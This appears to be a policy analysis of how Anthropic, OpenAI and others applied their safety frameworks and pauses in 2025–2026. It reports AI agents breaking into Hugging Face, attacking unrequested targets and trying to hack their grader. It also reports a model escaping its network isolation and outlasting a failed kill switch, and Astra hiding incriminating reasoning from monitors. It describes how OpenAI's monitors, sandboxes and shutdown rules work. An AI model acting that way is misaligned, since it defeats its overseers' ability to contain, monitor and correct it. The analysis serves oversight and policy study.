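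Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research, but held that view "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up research. It also admitted it had found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

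Anthropic may also have broken a smaller promise. Version 3.0 of its policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deployed" a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began and apparently weeks after the first partners got access.

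*Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that Anthropic probably broke the first rule, because partners' early access looks like the same kind of deployment as the one it announced in April. One reader replied that "public deployment" more naturally means access for the general public, in which case the rule did not apply. That reading is fair, but Anthropic cited this rule in the system card when explaining why it was updating its risk assessment.

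How the 30-day rule applied is less clear. Anthropic found the risk from misaligned behaviour to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is debatable whether that increase is significant. The policy also set no deadline for deciding this, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before making the determination that starts the 30 days. The essay argues that the delay itself mattered little for safety, but that a company that can't follow a simple checklist may do worse with harder rules.

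Anthropic released its next-generation model in two forms, described in its *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card*. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. This arrangement recovers most of the sales that a restricted release gives up, but it makes the public's safety depend on Fable 5's safeguards, whereas with Mythos Preview it had depended on who had access. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-5.6 in June differed in that the government had requested them.

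### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Google DeepMind already had one, and Meta published its own shortly before Paris. xAI had only a draft. It promised a finished version within three months and published it in August, about three months after that deadline.

Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model, available in March 2025. Obsolete reported that the company published no safety report on the model for weeks, and that the first one, in April, had little detail. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a safety report only in August. Until a company publishes a report, outsiders cannot check whether it tested the model against its thresholds, which is most of what they could check under these frameworks.

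Google DeepMind's models also began to reach its early-warning thresholds in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August, reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early warning does not by itself delay a release, and Google released both models.

### Why no threshold stopped a training run

Most of the thresholds that companies came near did not require a halt. High capability at OpenAI and ASL-3 at Anthropic required safeguards, and both companies had enough safeguards ready to proceed. OpenAI's halt clause applied only to Critical models, and the company had not yet found any of its models to be Critical. Anthropic's 2023 policy could have stopped training if the company's security had fallen short of ASL-3, but Anthropic narrowed the security standard before first having to meet it. By the time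 Anthropic's doubts about automated research became serious, it had withdrawn its promise to pause.

The thresholds may not have been reached. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were borderline cases, and neither company was ignoring good evidence of a more severe capability. But the people who interpreted unclear results knew which conclusions would be least burdensome, and in this period companies were most willing to take precautions under uncertainty when they had already built the safeguards.

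The closest thing to a halt in mid-2026 came when OpenAI paused staff access to its model for very long tasks, which it reported in July. OpenAI was responding to what the model had done, not to a capability rating or threshold.

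## OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, August to September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra might be Critical, a level for which its framework did not yet specify safeguards. It paused some training, delayed Astra's release and held back its largest planned training run while it improved security. Other work on Astra continued throughout. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

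### From first warning to release

In July, agents running on a different OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI responded by pausing much of its research use of frontier models and was still deciding which activities could safely restart when it received Astra's test results.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI announced this the next day. It had rated no earlier model above High in cybersecurity. The company said it would tighten security around its more capable models and pause any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It would also monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

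Constantin (2026) suggested in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do. That is roughly right if it refers to slowing development. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, but had not announced a slowdown in training.

On 18 August, OpenAI explained what it had paused and said it needed a broader approach to safety than its current framework. Eight days later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that some work was still on hold and Astra's release was still delayed.

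On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks.

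This is strong evidence of unusual ability, but the expert tests OpenAI described cover only two kinds of target, and one definition of Critical requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have generalised from these results. Generalising would have been sensible, because a model that can break into a modern browser and operating system can probably break into many other systems.

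OpenAI released Astra two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version has monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

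### What stopped and what continued

On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". That fits the details it gave better than "paused", which is too strong if taken literally.

| Activity | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
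|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Paused it straight after the July incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Paused it for two weeks | By 18 August, at a smaller scale |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back | 28 August |
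| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused it from 7 August | Case by case, with safety research first |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra training and testing that met the requirements | Let it continue | Did not stop |
| Astra's public release | Delayed it | 3 September |

The two-week pause, which attracted much of the attention, is weak evidence that the capability threshold worked. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. It did not give a start date, so the pause may have begun before anyone at the company suspected that Astra was Critical. The incident would have been a good reason to pause even if Astra had been no better at hacking than Sol.

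The restrictions specific to Astra are more relevant because OpenAI imposed them in response to the model's test results, before Astra had caused any publicly known harm, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. Once OpenAI thought the model might be Critical, it required its strictest level of security for all Astra work, though on 18 August a "significant number" of activities had yet to meet it. OpenAI also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

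The hold on the largest run affected Astra's successors more than the model OpenAI released in September. OpenAI said that month that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. It could finish and release the current version while the largest run was on hold. A company may find a delay easier to accept when it has a strong model nearly ready than when the delay would leave it with nothing new to sell.

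OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The size of the cost and delays is hard to check because the company did not say when it would otherwise have released Astra, how much computing power sat idle, or what share of its training continued. The 21 days between the first warning and the restart of the largest run are only a rough measure, because OpenAI was already delaying some work after the July incident and other work remained on hold after the restart.

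### The safeguards OpenAI added

OpenAI's main security change was stronger isolation. It now runs code written by its models in more secure sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep software separate from other systems. It also separated risky work from the internet and removed shared services that a model might exploit. These changes were meant to prevent a model from reaching the internet or the company's other networks through a single breach. As of 18 August, OpenAI had defined these requirements and started but not finished implementing them.

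The second change was wider monitoring. Before August, OpenAI had mainly monitored its internal use of frontier models and its largest training runs. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. Detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anything worrying goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning in full.

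OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies considerably. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the compute for a whole training run. If inference and updating each took half of a training run's compute, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. That is still a lot of compute for a company whose progress depends on it, and using it for monitoring is a better sign of commitment than a promise to be careful.

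The 30-minute rule requires a pause after the most serious alerts unless staff can show within that time that the alert is false. This default matters because people who have to justify an interruption often let work continue. According to Axios, on-call staff had decided before the Hugging Face breach that they did not need to stop an evaluation, and OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Under the new rule, staff who were unsure would have to pause.

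Third, OpenAI changed its training, applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning and requiring stronger evidence throughout that a model behaves as intended. In one test, an automated reviewer blocked something Astra was trying to do. The model could stop or look for a safer method, but OpenAI counted it as a failure if Astra tried a similar command again or exploited a weak setting to get round the reviewer. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra set off about half as many alerts for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

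But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the new monitors rely on that reasoning. The detectors that inspect a model's internal activity may partly compensate, since they don't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI still concluded that it needed ways to check alignment besides reading a model's reasoning.

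### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin wrote that the company's steps followed the framework's rules for a model that capable. That is a fair description of the added security, but less clearly of the halt. OpenAI did not mention the halt clause in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, so outsiders have to infer how the company interpreted it.

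The reading most favourable to OpenAI is that the clause took effect on 1 September, when the company determined that Astra was Critical. It published its requirements for a Critical cyber model the same day. On this reading, OpenAI never had a confirmed Critical model without specified safeguards, so it never had to halt, and its pauses in August were voluntary.

OpenAI can also argue that it complied even if the clause applied from 7 August. That day it listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. It paused the Astra work that did not meet them. The remaining work therefore continued under safeguards OpenAI had specified, and the clause does not require it to publish its standard before restarting.

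The less favourable reading is that the clause applies whenever a model is Critical, and not only once the company is certain, because a model is equally dangerous before and after its developer finishes testing it. OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating largely by gathering more evidence, so Astra may well have been Critical already in early August. On this reading, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development at the first warning, but some training and testing continued.

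On this reading, the 7 August list was not enough to lift the halt. The list named kinds of controls but not how well they had to work, and 11 days later OpenAI was still putting its new requirements into practice. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it published what safeguards for a Critical cyber model had to achieve. It may have decided on this standard internally before the restart, but it has not published any document showing this.

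The less favourable reading seems closer to the purpose of the clause. If a company could wait for certainty before halting, it could keep developing a model through the weeks when it knew least about the danger. A company that wanted to avoid a halt would also have a reason to test slowly. There is no evidence that OpenAI tested slowly, and it announced its doubts within a day of forming them. But it is hard to call this a halt to Astra's development, because OpenAI reported that some of it continued.

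The clause makes no exception for safety work, so a strict halt would have stopped that work on Astra too. OpenAI would have had a good defence if it had continued only safety work, but it did not state in its announcements how much of the continued work on Astra was for safety.

### The framework OpenAI has not updated

In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not do so before Astra reached that level. The statement was weaker than a promise, and the company may not have foreseen how quickly its models would improve. Still, it had more than 15 months to make the update before the first warning about Astra.

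On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's announcement that day promised only to "evolve" the framework and gave no deadline. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. The company's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described its practices but was not a new version of the framework. OpenAI had apparently still not published one by early December.

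The delay matters because the requirements OpenAI published for Astra cover only cyberattacks. If its next model were Critical in biology or AI self-improvement, the same halt clause would apply, and the framework would again lack a standard for the company to meet. Staff would have to write one while an important model was on hold, as they did in August.

The cyber requirements are also loose, because they say safeguards must "robustly prevent" serious misuse but set no maximum acceptable failure rate. In 2025, AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI's framework was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. The requirements for Astra are more specific about which attacks the safeguards must stop, but not about how reliably they must stop them.

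### A second pause in September

OpenAI paused training again about three weeks after releasing Astra. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. This delay was separate from the August slowdown.

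The incident took place on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that an internal research model was working on a question in a restricted training environment when it found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot.

This was an early test of the safeguards OpenAI had announced in August, and they only partly worked. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, twice as fast as the company's target, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run manually. If this alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

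The isolation also failed. OpenAI had wanted its network controls to hold even after a single breach, but one gap was enough for this model to reach the internet. The company was still strengthening its systems, so the August plan should not be judged as a finished defence. But OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August on the grounds that the new requirements were in place, and the September incident suggests that requirements can be in place without the controls working.

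OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that its fixes worked and doing more adversarial testing, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. It abandoned the training run of the model that had reached the internet and planned a new one with better alignment. OpenAI said training would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (Beaumont, 2026).

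| | August slowdown | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | The July incident, then signs that Astra might be Critical | An internal model's unauthorised internet access on 20 September |
| Role of a capability threshold | Led to the restrictions specific to Astra | None reported |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning, the largest planned run, and Astra work below the security standard | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
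| Condition for restarting | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment | Confirmed fixes and more adversarial testing |
| Main restart | 28 August | 1 October |

The September pause was broader and came closer to a halt, although no capability threshold appears to have triggered it. The conditions for ending it were also somewhat clearer, because confirming that a known gap is closed is a more definite task than gathering "more evidence of alignment". But OpenAI again set the conditions after the pause began and decided for itself when it had met them.

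On 28 September the company also delayed a new version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps with difficult tasks, but it may also lead a model to look for ways round a restriction when it should stop. OpenAI delayed the release because of how the model behaved and did not announce that the model had crossed a new threshold.

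That same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Under Version 2 of the framework, a halt depends on a model's capability. The proposed rule would require the company to argue that a large run was safe before continuing it, whatever the model had scored. It would have applied to the model that escaped on 20 September, whether or not that model was Critical. However, OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

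Training resumed three days later, on 1 October, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The same report says OpenAI had begun searching its research systems for weaknesses that might let a model escape, and had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected to its agents. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

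The run that OpenAI held back in August therefore restarted on 28 August. The September pause covered training of the most capable models, so it presumably stopped the run again. The run could have continued from 1 October. It is unclear whether the model OpenAI abandoned came from that run. If it did, the restart in October was a new attempt.

### Criticism of OpenAI's safety work

In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI responded that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) noted that METR had not evaluated those fixes. In another response that month, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI wrote that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable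 as GPT-6 Astra.

METR reviewed a system that OpenAI has since expanded, so the review does not establish how well the present one works. It does support OpenAI's decision to slow down in August, and it makes one of the company's reassurances a little less convincing. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Safeguards with gaps can still stop a particular attack, but the claim would be stronger if an outside evaluator had run those tests.

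People have also questioned whether OpenAI supports its safety staff enough. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because a company can move people to other groups and still regard their work as continuing. If the report was right, OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team shortly before the company's first Critical finding.

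By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

The events of August and September support that reply, limited as it is, because the company slowed down twice in two months and made real sacrifices to do so. They are weaker evidence against Robinson's complaint, since a company with a poor safety culture can still stop work after an embarrassing incident, when continuing would look reckless. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence in OpenAI's favour, because staff imposed them in response to test results. But the shutdown that failed on 20 September was a routine control, which a careful organisation would have tested before relying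 on it.

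## Anthropic's training delay and the calls to slow down, September to December 2026

OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed a break-in, worrying test results and an escape. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model without reporting any such trigger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a voluntary first step towards slowing the whole industry, which he had been calling for since September.

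### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

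His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had already had similar but milder incidents.

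Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. Models then could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so the extra time would have given researchers little to study. Researchers now have plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. In September, Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and did not promise to slow its work by any particular amount.

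*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Slowing American companies alone could therefore gain at best the low end of the year or two he wanted. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which is partly why he also wants strict export controls.

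### The answers of 12 September

The heads of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

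Of the three rivals, only Altman added anything specific. He pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had, and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's and Hassabis's statements, as Berkowitz quotes them, contain no promise. None of the three named a model he would delay or said how much he would slow down.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies, or an election-season trick. That was a fair test. OpenAI did pause training later that month, but it did so because a model had reached the internet without permission. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January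 as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models. Amodei had given that process as his first reason to slow down. Hassabis's endorsement evidently committed Google DeepMind to very little, although a company can use AI in its research and still pace itself.

### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, which Amodei explained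 as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The essay also described three other restrictions.

| Step | What it holds back | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of training for the next generation | Smaller-scale research and development | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
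| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with that model | 14 days after training |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | When the classifiers that block misuse are good enough |
| Limited internal deployment | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | Once testing and controls satisfy Anthropic |

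Some news reports conflated the training delay with the release pause. Johnson, for example, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but Anthropic has not begun to pretrain that model. The release pause affects models that are much closer to launch, and Eadicicco (2026) reported it as a separate measure in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

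*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from the company's main capability teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. These moves may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay will, since they have no end date. The company had also put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

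Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up nearly half the lead. METR also estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, so six weeks would cover about as much progress as 12 weeks did a year earlier. But Amodei says in a footnote that continuing smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

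Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show how much the delay affected the price, particularly after a weekend of unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Still, the rise is slight evidence that shareholders will not always punish a company for holding back.

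### What kind of commitment the delay is

Anthropic announced the pretraining delay after deciding on it, and had not promised anyone outside the company beforehand that it would happen. Training had been due to start in November, so the delay had probably already begun by the 30th.

No published threshold seems to have required the delay. On 10 November Anthropic had announced that it met its threshold for automated AI research, but under its policy this requires a delay only if the company has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. Amodei's remark about how close the companies are suggests that he doesn't think Anthropic has a clear lead, and he presented the delay as voluntary. He hopes to formalise the November steps over time, but Parekh reports that for now he calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

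Of the five parts of an if-then commitment, the delay clearly specifies only what stops. Anthropic named the safeguards it wants to improve, but no one else could measure whether it is "satisfied with our safety and security progress." It set no capability threshold, it alone decides when to resume, and it needs no exceptions because it can end the delay at any time.

A rule would have been more predictable. If Anthropic had promised not to start pretraining until its security reached a named standard, its staff would have known what to build and by when, and governments and rivals could have planned around the promise. The November delay gives them little idea of whether Amodei will also delay the training run after this one, or for how long.

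Leaving the decision to the company does allow more flexibility, though. Anthropic could delay training because its security and alignment work was not good enough for the next model, without first establishing that a dangerous capability existed. A clause like OpenAI's, which requires a halt only when a model is Critical, could not have required this delay because Anthropic's next model does not exist yet. A voluntary delay also spares assessors some of the pressure that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic, where staff knew that one finding could force a very costly pause. But the same flexibility lets a company resume early, or skip the next delay when a rival is about to overtake it.

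The delay's main weakness is that it is hard to verify. An auditor can check whether a company obeyed a rule by comparing the date of a test result with the date training stopped, but checking a voluntary delay requires knowing when training would otherwise have begun. If the chips for a training run were going to arrive five weeks late, for example, a company could announce a six-week delay for safety and give up only one week. There is no evidence that Anthropic did anything like this, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they never saw the original schedule.

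METR's evaluators at Anthropic might be able to see a dated training plan and confirm that it changed for the reasons Amodei gave. They probably couldn't publish the plan. In its October assessment of Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and even one sentence confirming the old date would make the delay much more credible.

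A company could keep a pause rule as a minimum and still delay further whenever it saw fit. Anthropic had both the rule and that discretion until it dropped its pause commitment in February, so its November delay was discretionary.

### The speed limit

The 14-day wait is more like a rule than the pretraining delay is, since it specifies when it starts, how long it lasts and what the company may not do. After Anthropic finishes training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model for two weeks in research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models.

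The wait ends on the fifteenth day whether or not anyone has found the model to be safe. It gives evaluators time to notice a problem, but by itself it doesn't require them to resolve one. The wording is also ambiguous. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work, capability work or both.

Staff can keep using the old model during the wait, so how much the wait slows Anthropic depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model let them get 20 percent more done each day, going without it for 14 days would set them back by a little over two days. If it doubled their output, they would lose a week. The setback therefore grows as AI takes over more of the research, which makes sense for a measure meant to restrain self-improvement.

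Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him describing a spectrum of self-improvement. It runs from using AI to filter data and speed up calculations on chips, which companies have done for years, to a model building its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks the latter may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to do. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two without banning ordinary research tools.

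### Amodei's proposed pacing law

The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The other four are:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
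- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- The government would pace the frontier itself, by one of two methods.

The first method caps the computing power companies use for AI research and development. The second blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause was warranted.

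This second method would turn the if-then commitment into law. In February, Anthropic had argued that it could not keep such a promise alone while careless rivals carried on, and a law binding all American frontier companies would remove much of that objection. But someone would still have to define the thresholds and judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Having an agency do this instead of company executives would address the conflict of interest but not the measurement problems.

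The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, prefers the cap. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), supports the principles on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block models. But the group expects contested judgement calls, given the state of the science of risk assessment. Inspectors could verify a cap by counting chips and hours, without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But a cap slows a company with excellent safeguards as much as one with none, so it gives neither a reason to improve its safeguards. Which method is better depends largely on whether regulators will be able to judge safeguards well in the next year or two, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's experience with their own thresholds isn't encouraging.

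Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on both points.

### Limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay describes the need to keep people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold.

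The second principle closely resembles the halt clause OpenAI already had. Its scope is new because Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits together, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first principle goes further than any threshold in the companies' frameworks because it could restrict a model for being too intelligent in general, even if nobody had identified a specific weapon or attack it could help with.

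OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four is equivalent, on average, to choosing between four equally likely options for the next piece of text, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise, and developers can compare it across models if they use the same text. But a limit "relative to people" also requires a way to infer a model's abilities from its perplexity and compare them with people's. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss a large gain in ability.

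Downes thinks the proposal amounts to "no limits". Altman's own explanation partly supports this. He said the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Such a limit may still hold a company back for years if an independent body has to agree to each increase. But Downes is right if the companies can raise it themselves whenever they feel confident.

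### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project modelled how long Anthropic's steps and Amodei's proposal would delay dangerous capabilities. Its figures are medians from very wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, with other research continuing | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
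| 60 to 90 day wait, as a legal requirement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and the last row is based on the generous assumptions that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, in the model, a six-week delay has an effect of well under a week. That is much less impressive than Amodei's "very substantial", but he was comparing six weeks with the gap between companies. He also wanted the time to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic does so before training begins, the delay could be worthwhile even though dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time.

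Olle Häggström, another critic, made a simpler calculation about the 14-day wait. If Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach a model it can no longer stop, and no progress happens during each wait, the waits add up to 84 days, which he finds hopelessly inadequate. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 360 to 540 days. But research continues with older models during the waits, which is one reason the AI Futures Project's estimates are much lower.

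Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position the writer Scott Alexander had recently argued against. The dispute is largely about whether a lone pause would make rivals and governments more careful or just let someone else take the lead.

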